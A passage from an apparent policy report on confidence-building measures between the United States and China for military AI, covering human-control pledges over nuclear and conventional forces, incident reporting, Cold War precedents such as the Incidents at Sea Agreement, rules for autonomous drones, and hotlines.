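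The public knows about this agreement from Bessent's interview. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the news agency's Russian-language account, reports that Xi called on both countries to prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is close to what Xi had said in Washington and does not single out military decisions, so it is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

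Bessent had negotiated with the Chinese on AI before the September visit and had just returned from Shenzhen, so there is little reason to doubt that the presidents discussed it. But a treasury secretary does not command military forces, and a television interview is a poor record of a commitment. If an autonomous Chinese drone attacked an American ship, American officials would have no Chinese text to cite. In the reverse case, Chinese officials could quote Bessent but would have no American text to cite.

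The agreement as Bessent described it is much broader than Lima because it covers conventional forces. How much broader depends on which of the three sentences is used. Read literally, the one about human involvement in "any military decisions" would rule out weapons that the US Navy has used for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically because a sailor might be too slow. Neither government is likely to have meant that. The other two sentences concern only "major" actions or operations, and nobody has said publicly what makes an action major.

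A declaration that covers only major military operations needs a test for which operations are major. The test might be the number of weapons, the number of expected deaths or the nature of the target, and each would give a different answer for a single drone that fires on a coast guard vessel. The shot is minor if measured by the number of weapons, but its consequences could make it the most important event of that year. Many of the crises that military AI could plausibly start would begin with something this small, so a declaration limited to major operations may miss them. Listing the acts covered would work better than ranking acts by size. For example, two governments could agree that a person must approve any use of weapons against each other's crewed ships and aircraft.

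"Involved" is weaker than "control." A person who enters a patrol area into a drone's computer is involved in whatever the drone does there, and so is someone who only watches a screen. The table shows how the three statements apply to the same set of military functions. "Unclear" means that each government could defend its own reading.

| Function | Lima, 2024 (both leaders) | Washington, 2026 (Xi only) | Shenzhen, 2026 (Bessent's account) |
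|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Assessing a warning of nuclear attack | Not covered | Unclear: a person might supervise the system without checking each warning | Unclear: a warning is not a military action, but may be part of a decision |
| Selecting targets for a conventional strike | Not covered | Unclear: approving a whole list might count as control | A person who approves the strike may be enough |
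| Drafting war plans | Not covered | Unclear | A person who adopts the plan may be enough |
| A patrol drone opening fire on a boat | Not covered | Unclear: depends on whether control means approval or the ability to stop it | Unclear: depends on whether one shot is "major" |

The two governments will have chances to put their military understanding in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A single sentence published by both governments would give Bessent's account the same standing as the Lima statement. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected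 global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding has nothing to do with competition over AI. That may be true of nuclear launch, but a military that expects to win by acting faster will see human approval as a disadvantage.

### The three-power pledge of 2022 and the Political Declaration

The United States, Britain and France had already made a more careful promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to keep "human control and involvement" over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

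"Informing" covers some of what the Lima statement leaves out. An officer who judges whether a missile warning is real is taking an action critical to informing the president's decision, so replacing that officer with software would at least raise the question of whether the pledge allows it. "Executing" covers the steps after the decision. Governments can still disagree about which actions are critical, and "involvement" has the same weakness as in Bessent's account. China has never accepted this wording in a statement with the United States. The United States secured China's agreement in 2024 partly by accepting a narrower sentence, whether or not its negotiators saw that as a concession.

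The United States tried to spread the broader version in February 2023, when it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding standards that any state could endorse. The draft included the nuclear sentence from 2022, but the final version, released that November, omitted it. Washington may have dropped the sentence because most of the states it wanted to attract have no nuclear weapons, and some oppose any text that appears to accept their use.

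The remaining provisions concern how armed forces build and supervise AI. Endorsing states accept that senior officials should oversee systems with serious consequences, that each system should have a well-defined purpose, and that militaries should test it throughout its life. They also accept that militaries should train personnel to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, and should be able to detect unintended behavior and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

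These measures could prevent some crises. For example, a navy that can switch off a malfunctioning drone is less likely to cause an incident with another country. But the declaration doesn't prohibit any weapon or require endorsing states to report a failure to the country it affected. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The standards therefore apply mainly within a group of American allies and partners, whose forces are unlikely to fight each other.

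### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Each of the three summits so far has produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
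| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The call from The Hague was modest. The endorsing governments recognized that military AI carries risks and encouraged each other to develop national strategies and keep talking. Russia was not invited to the summit, and Israel attended but did not endorse the call. The Seoul blueprint was more concrete and, according to Reuters, mentioned the importance of human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint. It accepted a similar principle in Lima two months later, so the nuclear principle was probably not the obstacle. China may prefer to make such commitments directly to the United States, or in a forum that American allies did not create.

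The governments at A Coruña discussed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed them. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defense minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, saying that governments want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves while Russia and China move fast.

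REAIM lost China's support when its text became more specific, and had lost American support by its third summit. The added detail may not explain the American loss, because the US government had changed in between and had grown more hostile to international rules on AI. The forum now has least to offer on the US-Chinese rivalry, where a crisis would be most dangerous. Its work may be more useful for relations between smaller military powers, or as a source of wording that others can borrow.

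### The vote at the United Nations

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. In the resolution, supporters called for human control over any of these systems that use AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so it is not binding.

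The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The American vote is striking because the United States had promised human control over nuclear use in 2022 and again in Lima. A likely explanation is that the resolution covers whole systems of command, control and communication, including the software that handles warnings and messages. The nuclear powers are modernizing these systems and regard their design as secret. A country may be willing to say that its president will decide on nuclear use, but not want states without nuclear weapons to set conditions for the systems that support that decision.

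The vote has some use as a political signal. It shows that a large majority of governments think human control concerns everyone, since fallout and economic collapse would spread beyond the states at war. Diplomats can cite it when they press the nuclear powers for details. But the two states that own most of the world's nuclear weapons oppose the resolution, so it does little to reassure either about the other, and that reassurance is the main benefit of a bilateral declaration.

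### When the person only approves

All these texts assume that a person who is present will make the decision. Sun Chenghao warns that the human role is often a formality, and concludes that a government must be able to demonstrate that human control is real, not just assert it.

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. The report cited six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was male. The sources said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

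If the officers' account is right, a human was in the loop for every target. An officer working at that pace could approve 180 targets an hour. This process would satisfy Bessent's condition that a human be involved, as well as most of the declarations described above. It would not meet the standard of meaningful human control in the Brookings glossary, because the officers did not have enough information to judge whether an attack was lawful.

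Besides requiring a person to be present, a declaration could require that the person have information from a source other than the AI, enough time to use it, and the authority to say no without being punished. For nuclear warning, this might mean that an officer must see data from both satellites and ground radars before reporting an attack. Petrov had time and a reason to doubt the warning, but he later described his judgment as close to a guess.

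Records can also show whether human control is real. Sun proposes that militaries log the cases in which an AI system's output differs from what they expected. The same logs could include how often officers reject the system's recommendations. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and officers review 1,000 recommendations properly, they should reject about 100. Only two rejections would suggest that they are approving almost everything without proper review. The count could also be low because the system has improved, so someone would have to check a sample of the decisions independently.

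Governments will not hand such logs to a rival, because they would reveal how well the system works and whom it targets. But governments could use the logs at home and tell the rival what standard they apply. This would make the promise more believable, though the rival still could not fully check it.

### The case for a simple norm, and what Kahl would add

Adding such conditions makes a declaration harder to agree on. Colin Kahl argues that detailed, verifiable agreements are especially difficult for AI because software with military uses sits in both civilian and military networks, and an outside observer can hardly tell even which military drones run on AI. The openness needed to find out could expose weaknesses and help spies. Kahl therefore favors steps that both countries can take without regret, even if neither can verify that the other has taken them.

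The nuclear reductions of 1991 offer some support for moving fast. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment abroad, and Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later. The two sides removed thousands of weapons from service without a signed agreement, although the United States later complained that Russia had not fully kept its side. A treaty on the same weapons would have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush's announcement.

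The comparison with AI is imperfect because Bush and Gorbachev promised things that satellites and foreign officials could partly observe, and both wanted to move weapons out of an unstable country. The two governments at Lima also shared an interest, since no leader is eager to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. This probably explains why they could agree, but it also means the agreement required little change from either country. A simple norm works less well for targeting or drone warfare, where each military may gain by letting the machine act first.

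A modest norm can still become more valuable as technology improves. Few officers today would trust AI with a launch decision. If future systems prove more accurate than people at spotting a real attack, some officers will argue for removing the human, and they will then have to make the case against the existing promise in public, or at least to their president.

Kahl proposes that each country also promise not to use AI to "interfere with" the systems through which the other commands its nuclear forces. This would supplement the Lima promise, which limits what a government lets AI do within its own forces. Even with a person firmly in control, a leader who fears that an intruder is about to cut the link to the country's missiles has a reason to use them early.

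In their first arms control treaties, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other means that each used to check compliance. Those treaties were legally binding and protected equipment that both sides knew they needed. A pledge on nuclear command would rest on similar logic, because neither country benefits if the other loses contact with its own weapons in a crisis.

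The boundaries would be difficult to draw. Sun notes that nuclear and conventional missions share missiles, bombers and satellite communication channels, so separating them is often technically infeasible. In a war over Taiwan, an American commander might want to jam a satellite that carries orders to Chinese conventional missiles but might also carry nuclear orders. The United States would have to either leave the satellite alone or accept that China could regard the attack as a breach. China would face the same choice with American satellites. Each country might have to identify the systems it considers off limits, which would also help the other find them.

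The two governments would also have to decide whether "interfere" includes entering a command network only to spy. An intruder who gains access to read messages can use the same access to disrupt the network later, and the victim may not be able to tell which the intruder intended. A ban on all entry is clearer and safer, but intelligence agencies on both sides would resist it.

A pledge not to interfere with warning systems should cover interference by any means, not just by AI. A human hacker can also disable such a system, and the defenders might never learn whether an AI agent did it. Under the broader pledge, investigators would not have to settle that question before deciding whether the other side had broken its word.

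## Notifications, information exchange and rules for encounters

Confidence-building measures deal with events a rival can see, such as an exercise, a missile launch or a ship changing course. A rival cannot check a promise of human control in the same way, because it cannot look inside a command center. A government can tell its rival in advance what its forces will do, explain how its systems are tested and can fail, or agree on how ships and aircraft behave when they meet. The rival can then compare what it was told with its own radar data and sailors' reports. The Atlantic Council traces the practice to the 1960s, after the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

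### Notice of exercises and missile launches

Preparations for a large military exercise can look like preparations for an attack, because both involve moving troops, fuel and ammunition toward a border. Cold War governments therefore agreed to announce exercises in advance, and later missile launches too.

| Agreement | Who sends what | When | What the receiver can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Each of 35 states announces exercises of more than 25,000 troops | 21 days before | Troops moving at that time and place are probably exercising |
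| Stockholm Document, 1986 | The same states announce exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days before | The same, with a right to send inspectors |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | The United States and the Soviet Union give the date, launch area and impact area of each long-range ballistic missile launch | At least 24 hours before | A launch that matches the notice is probably a test |
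| Strategic exercises agreement, 1989 | The same two countries announce one major exercise with heavy bombers a year | 14 days before | Bombers taking off in large numbers are probably training |

Once states routinely announce exercises, an unannounced one stands out, and the other side has a reason to ask about it. But a notice can be false. In February 2022 Russia said its troops in Belarus were taking part in an exercise that would end on February 20, and on February 24 they invaded Ukraine. States can also avoid scrutiny by declaring that an exercise falls below a size threshold. Later rules required states to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their joint exercise in 2017, and several NATO governments believed the real number was far higher.

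Advance notice of a launch only helps if it reaches the radar operators. On January 25, 1995, Russian operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. If software had been assessing the warning, someone would have had to enter the notice into it as well.

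Launch notices are narrower than exercise notices and have lasted better. Shoker and colleagues point out that the Russian military kept sending them to the United States during the war in Ukraine. China had no launch notification agreement with the United States when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in 2024, but it told Washington beforehand. It carried out another Pacific test in July 2026, and Perry World House said this highlighted the uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces. Even perfect launch notices wouldn't resolve that uncertainty, because they can identify a launch as a test but can't explain what the missiles are for.

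### Notice of exercises with drone swarms

Kahl proposes that the United States and China notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces, such as drone swarms, and afterward share what they learned about safety. In his list, Kahl does not specify how large an exercise must be to require notice or how early the notice should come.

The simplest threshold for announcing an exercise is probably the number of uncrewed craft, whether or not they use AI. Cold War thresholds based on troop numbers would not work, because a few dozen people might launch a thousand drones, and a threshold based on AI would fail because outsiders can't tell which drones use it. Two governments could agree, for example, to announce any exercise with more than 100 uncrewed craft operating together. The notice could give the dates, the area, the number of craft, whether they carry weapons and whom to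 call if one leaves the area.

If a drone then strayed out of the announced area, the other side could conclude an accident was plausible and would know whom to ask, though it could not rule out a deliberate probe. The report afterward might help more over time. If a navy learned from it that three of its rival's 400 drones had lost contact and circled until they ran out of fuel, it would recognize the same behavior in a crisis.

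Sun Chenghao goes further and proposes advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Notice of deployments is harder to agree on than notice of exercises, because a rival learns from it where real forces will be. The two militaries could start by adding an annex on uncrewed craft to the voluntary memorandum they signed in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities.

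### Agreeing on what to call a failure

Suppose a patrol drone fires on a coast guard vessel, and the government that owns the drone calls this a malfunction. The other government might take "malfunction" to mean a broken part. If the drone fired because its software misread a flare, it would then seem to have worked as designed, and the explanation would sound false even if it was honest.

To avoid this, Kahl suggests a bilateral taxonomy of failures and incidents, and shared definitions of the four kinds of disruption and destruction in Sisson's model. Preparatory work has been slow. In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, each side wrote its own glossary so that the other could see what it meant by its terms. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the two sides had still not completed a common glossary.

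Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing official dialogue whose first task would be to agree on shared definitions. It would also exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterward. Tsinghua CISS, which runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, recommends three categories from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. It considers misuse by nonstate actors the most promising place to start, which may be right politically. But the three categories are too coarse for military crises. A drone that fires without orders would count as a malfunction, but there is no obvious category for a navy that deliberately feeds false signals to a rival's software.

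A taxonomy is useful when officers can use it to fill in a form. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026), a brief based on remarks at United Nations talks in Geneva, recommends named points of contact and templates for incident reports. The reports would cover near misses and ambiguous events as well as serious failures. A report might state the type of system involved, what it did, whether it is still operating, what damage resulted and what caused the event.

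The cause should be optional in the first report, because engineers may not find it for months, if ever. If the form requires a cause, officials will delay the report or guess. From a report that omits the cause, the receiver can still learn that the sender regards the event as unintended and has switched the system off. The receiver may be able to confirm the shutdown by watching.

### Exchanging test methods without code

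Kahl also proposes that the two countries exchange their principles and documented processes for testing AI used in surveillance, command and weapons, "not code." A defense ministry might explain that it tests each system in bad weather and under jamming, who can refuse approval, and when it repeats the tests after a software update. It would send this explanation before deployment and revise it when the procedure changed. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) treats the testing of electronic warfare, reconnaissance drone swarms and decision-support software as separate problems, so one general description would probably not be enough.

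The receiver learns that a test procedure exists but not whether a particular drone passed. Still, if the procedure never mentions jamming, the receiver would have a reason to keep ships away from that drone near a jammer. Some of this material is already public. In 2023 the US Defense Department published an updated directive that required realistic testing and senior review of autonomous weapons.

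*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares such an exchange to American practice on the legal review of weapons. The United States encourages other countries to conduct these reviews but doesn't share its own reviews of specific weapons. CNAS also raises an objection: an exchange that helps a rival build more reliable AI also makes the rival's weapons more effective. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the system. Each country gains if the other's missile-warning software stops raising false alarms, but a navy might reasonably prefer that its rival's attack drones did not work.

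Shoker and colleagues propose exchanging the results of red teaming and evaluations as well as the methods. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a model do something harmful. An evaluation measures what a model can do with standard questions or tasks. Both show how a model behaves without revealing much about how its developer built it. Two governments could also run a red-teaming session together and watch the model respond. But testers see only the answers to the prompts they try, so a model can pass and still fail in a situation nobody thought of.

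This proposal grew out of a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held for companies, academics and officials. Its proceedings, by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, are an early catalogue of measures for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The list includes:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
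- system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and known risks
- watermarks and other records of where a piece of content came from
- joint red teaming and tabletop exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations.

The workshop argued for voluntary measures because they need fewer negotiators than a treaty and are easier to change as models improve. Safety research is also partly separate from performance research, so a country can share some safety research without helping its rival build a stronger model. The two are harder to separate for weapons, as the CNAS objection shows.

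Since 2023, companies and allied governments have acted on much of the list. The leading developers publish system cards. American and British government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but exempts systems built only for military use. SIPRI (2025), a research institute in Stockholm, suggests that talks on military AI borrow from the process behind that law, with a focus on risks and an oversight body based on information. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is the item on which Washington and Beijing have made the most progress. The two militaries have not publicly reported exchanging any test results.

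### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Notices and test procedures help officials at a desk, but a warship captain 100 yards from a rival's ship needs rules that both crews already know. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Federation of American Scientists records that the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and that the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two countries signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas on May 25, 1972.

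The agreement is legally binding and works in four ways:

- Signals: ships announce their intentions with internationally recognized or specially agreed signals. They also warn the other side's ships when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Banned conduct: crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
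- Advance notice: each side gives three to five days' warning, as a rule, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Complaints: each navy reports incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review them.

The U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement sets no minimum distances. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct and a promise that they could return to the question. A fixed distance might have encouraged captains to sail right up to it. The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines, which *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes to American insistence.

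Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. The agreement may not explain the whole drop, because the superpowers were also improving relations generally and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. A history by David Winkler, reviewed in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, lists just over 300 reportable incidents involving the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies between 1972 and 2016. At 40 a year, the Soviet navy alone would have passed 300 in eight years, so the two counts must cover different things and are hard to compare.

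Better evidence comes from how individual complaints were handled. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the landing ship Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days and two more later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim the agreement had been breached. The delegation went but skipped the lavish entertainment, and Soviet officers repeatedly told the Americans that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

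The reviews continued through 1983. Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped." He also said the United States had changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American commander in the Pacific as saying that he invoked the agreement and told the Soviets to "cut it out," and that they did. Both accounts come from Americans with reason to be proud of the agreement, but they describe specific behavior that changed after a complaint.

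The rules worked less well when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had the right to be where it was. In February 1988 two American warships entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. Soviet ships bumped them deliberately, not because either crew had misread the other. The governments resolved the dispute the next year by agreeing on how to interpret the law of passage through territorial waters.

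### Weaker successors between the United States and China

Disagreements like the one off Crimea are normal in the waters near China. The South China Morning Post's *US and China should learn from the Cold War* describes two decades of talks in which the Americans wanted to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters, while the Chinese answered that the encounters should simply stop.

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It took many provisions from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, including annual meetings, but the U.S. Naval Institute notes that it left out the system of signals. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. In 2014 the two militaries added a memorandum on safe behavior between surface ships, which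 they extended to aircraft in 2015. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls such understandings ambiguous and voluntary and argues for a binding agreement that would force the two governments to confront their different readings of the law.

Incidents have continued. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded over 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

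A binding agreement might not help much. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo argues against one, partly because Chinese coast guard ships, cargo vessels and fishing trawlers carry out much of the harassment, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover them. Pedrozo adds that international rules for preventing collisions are better established now than in 1972. But those rules cover how ships avoid each other and do not forbid a crew to aim a missile launcher at another ship.

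### A vessel without a crew

On December 15, 2016, a Chinese navy ship used a small boat to take an American underwater glider about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The glider was an unarmed drone that measured water temperature and salinity. The American survey ship Bowditch was about 500 yards away and preparing to recover it. The Bowditch's crew asked for the glider back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. China's defense ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days later.

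None of the existing encounter rules clearly applied. The 2014 memorandum concerned surface ships. China was not a party to the 1972 agreement, which in any case defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and covers only manned aircraft. New definitions would be easy to write, but the rules would still depend on somebody being on board.

| Rule from 1972 | How a crew follows it | Problem without a crew |
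|---|---|---|
| Signal intentions | An officer reads flags, lights or radio calls and answers | The craft may not recognize a signal or have any means of answering |
| Do not simulate attacks | Sailors keep guns and launchers pointed away | A sensor that follows everything nearby can look as if it is aiming a weapon |
| Approach with caution and prudence | A pilot judges what would look threatening | Software needs a distance and a speed |
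| Report incidents through attachés | The captain describes what happened | The only record may be on the craft, and the rival may have taken it |

The United States protested the theft of the glider in 2016, and nobody expected it to respond with force. A similar theft would be more dangerous if the drone carried weapons and could defend itself.

### An agreement for autonomous craft

CNAS proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in 2021. It would set rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft, have countries give notice before deploying them in disputed areas, and let the two militaries consult when questions arise, possibly over a dedicated hotline. The agreement would not have to be binding, but CNAS thinks it should be written down so that each side knows what to expect.

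CNAS draws an analogy with prize law, which for centuries governed when warships and privateers could stop and seize other vessels. A captain weeks from home could not ask for orders, so the rules had to be settled before the ship sailed. An autonomous drone is in a similar position. A rival cannot see its code but can observe its behavior. If the drone must stay 500 meters from crewed ships, for example, any crew can measure whether it does. This is one reason to reconsider fixed distances, which the navies did without in 1972, and another is that software can keep to a distance more consistently than an irritated captain can.

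Two other ideas in the CNAS proposal look weaker. One is to mark craft with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. Many systems can switch between modes, and a rival who trusted an outdated or misunderstood mark could be worse off than with no mark. A mark showing only that nobody is on board would be less informative but harder to misread.

A country could also declare that its autonomous craft will never fire first but will return fire. CNAS argues that the result could be stable if every country adopted this rule. It depends on the craft correctly detecting when they have been fired at, and even a small error rate adds up when encounters are routine. As an invented example, suppose that in each encounter between two drones, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking something harmless for an attack. If the two countries' drones meet 5,000 times a year, the chance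 of at least one mistaken shot in a year is about 63%.

Kahl's pledge would require a person to authorize any use of weapons, including by AI-enabled craft, in peacetime and in routine encounters such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships. This would rule out automatic return fire. The drones in the example would make just as many mistakes, but each mistake would produce a request to fire, which an operator could refuse. This seems the better rule in peacetime because, although a drone might be lost while it waits for permission, a government can replace it.

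The pledge would require a drone to hold its fire whenever it lost contact with its operators. Underwater drones are often out of contact because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and a rival can jam the link to an aircraft. A rival who knew that a drone would hold its fire could jam it and then seize it. Crewed warships would also need an exception for guns like the Phalanx, because no navy would agree to switch them off while a rival's ship was following. Both sides would probably accept an exception that covered only weapons that fire at incoming missiles. Because the pledge covers peacetime, the two governments might disagree in a crisis about whether it still applied.

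Encounters also happen in networks. A 1989 American–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities covered interference with the other side's command and control networks. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) sets out the procedure. The affected side notifies the other, whose personnel check whether their own activities are responsible and, if so, promptly stop the interference. They do not have to explain who ordered it or why. A similar rule for AI agents could let a government recall an agent that had strayed into a military network without describing the espionage operation it came from.

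### Does Cold War experience apply?

Lonergan considers the Cold War a useful but incomplete guide to such measures between the United States and China. She expects differences in the political setting and the technology to create new difficulties and opportunities. She also thinks the measures should be judged by whether they reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, since they are not arms control and have no means of enforcement.

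By that standard, the annual review is the part of the 1972 agreement most worth copying. It requires officers to discuss specific events, and it worked while the two governments distrusted each other. Argüello likewise argues that states need predictability in military AI, which is possible without trust. The review might work even better for drones than for ships, because two captains will remember an encounter differently, while a drone can record its position and sensor readings throughout.

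Other parts carry over less well. The American and Soviet navies mostly met on the high seas, where each accepted the other's right to sail, but China does not accept American patrols near its coast. Destroyers behaved much the same from year to year, whereas a software update can change a drone's behavior overnight, so a description of that behavior can quickly go out of date. Private companies develop much of the AI and may have to join exchanges that used to involve only governments. The 1972 agreement took four years from proposal to signature, which is a long time in AI. A voluntary code that officers revise at each annual meeting would keep up with the technology better than a fixed text.

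A common objection is that confidence-building measures work only when relations are already good. CNAS concedes that military dialogues are hardest when governments need them most. For example, China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. The naval reviews of 1980 to 1983 and Russia's launch notices during the war in Ukraine are evidence against this objection.

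The objection is more convincing about starting such measures than about keeping them. The superpowers signed both the 1972 agreement and the 1988 launch agreement during thaws, and both agreements survived much worse relations. The maritime talks with China did not, probably because the two sides valued them differently. Soviet and American captains harassed each other and ran similar risks, so both navies would have lost something if the reviews had stopped. China saw the talks largely as something the Americans wanted, and could cancel them to show displeasure without losing much.

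Chinese military writing offers some support for this explanation. *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, by Ge, a researcher and officer in the People's Liberation Army, advises Beijing to pursue such measures with Washington, use private channels and make sure that concessions are roughly equal. It also recommends first building trust through cooperation in other areas, which the naval reviews suggest is helpful but not essential. Rules for uncrewed craft may require more equal concessions than rules for American patrols near China, because both navies now send drones far from home, where the other can seize them.

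## Hotlines and incident channels

Rules for encounters cannot cover everything that a drone or a software agent might do. When one does something unexpected, hotlines and incident channels are meant to let its owner explain this to the other government before that government acts. Setting up the equipment is usually easier than ensuring that someone will decide to send a message and that someone on the other side will be willing and able to answer it.

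### How a message travels between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded reports to Moscow through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. Because diplomatic channels were too slow, Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles.

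Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on August 30, 1963. It began as teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The governments preferred text to speech because translators could work from an exact wording and leaders could think before they answered, so the link was never the red telephone shown in films. The governments later added satellites, fax and email.

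| Step | On the 1963 link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A leader considers a matter urgent enough to use the link | Officers hide the event or report it late |
| Drafting | Advisers write the text in their own language | A hurried sentence reads like a threat |
| Authority to send | The president or premier approves the text | The leader is traveling, asleep or undecided |
| Transmission | Operators type the text into an encrypted teleprinter | Someone cuts the cable, as a Finnish farmer once did with a plow |
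| Authentication | The receiver decrypts it with a key tape that the sender's embassy has delivered | Someone steals or copies the key |
| Translation | The receiving side translates it | A translator softens or sharpens a word |
| Delivery | Operators take it to someone who can decide | It stops at a desk with no authority |
| Reply | The same steps run in the other direction | Nobody answers |

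The link faced its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled that an officer phoned him early in the morning to say Premier Alexei Kosygin was on the hotline and wanted the president. McNamara asked why the officer was calling him. The teleprinters were in the Pentagon, so staff had to arrange a connection to the White House.

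President Lyndon Johnson's first message addressed the Soviet premier as "Comrade Kosygin" because American operators had asked their colleagues in Moscow what to call him and used their answer. The Soviet ambassador, who was at the Moscow end, thought Johnson might be making fun of Kosygin.

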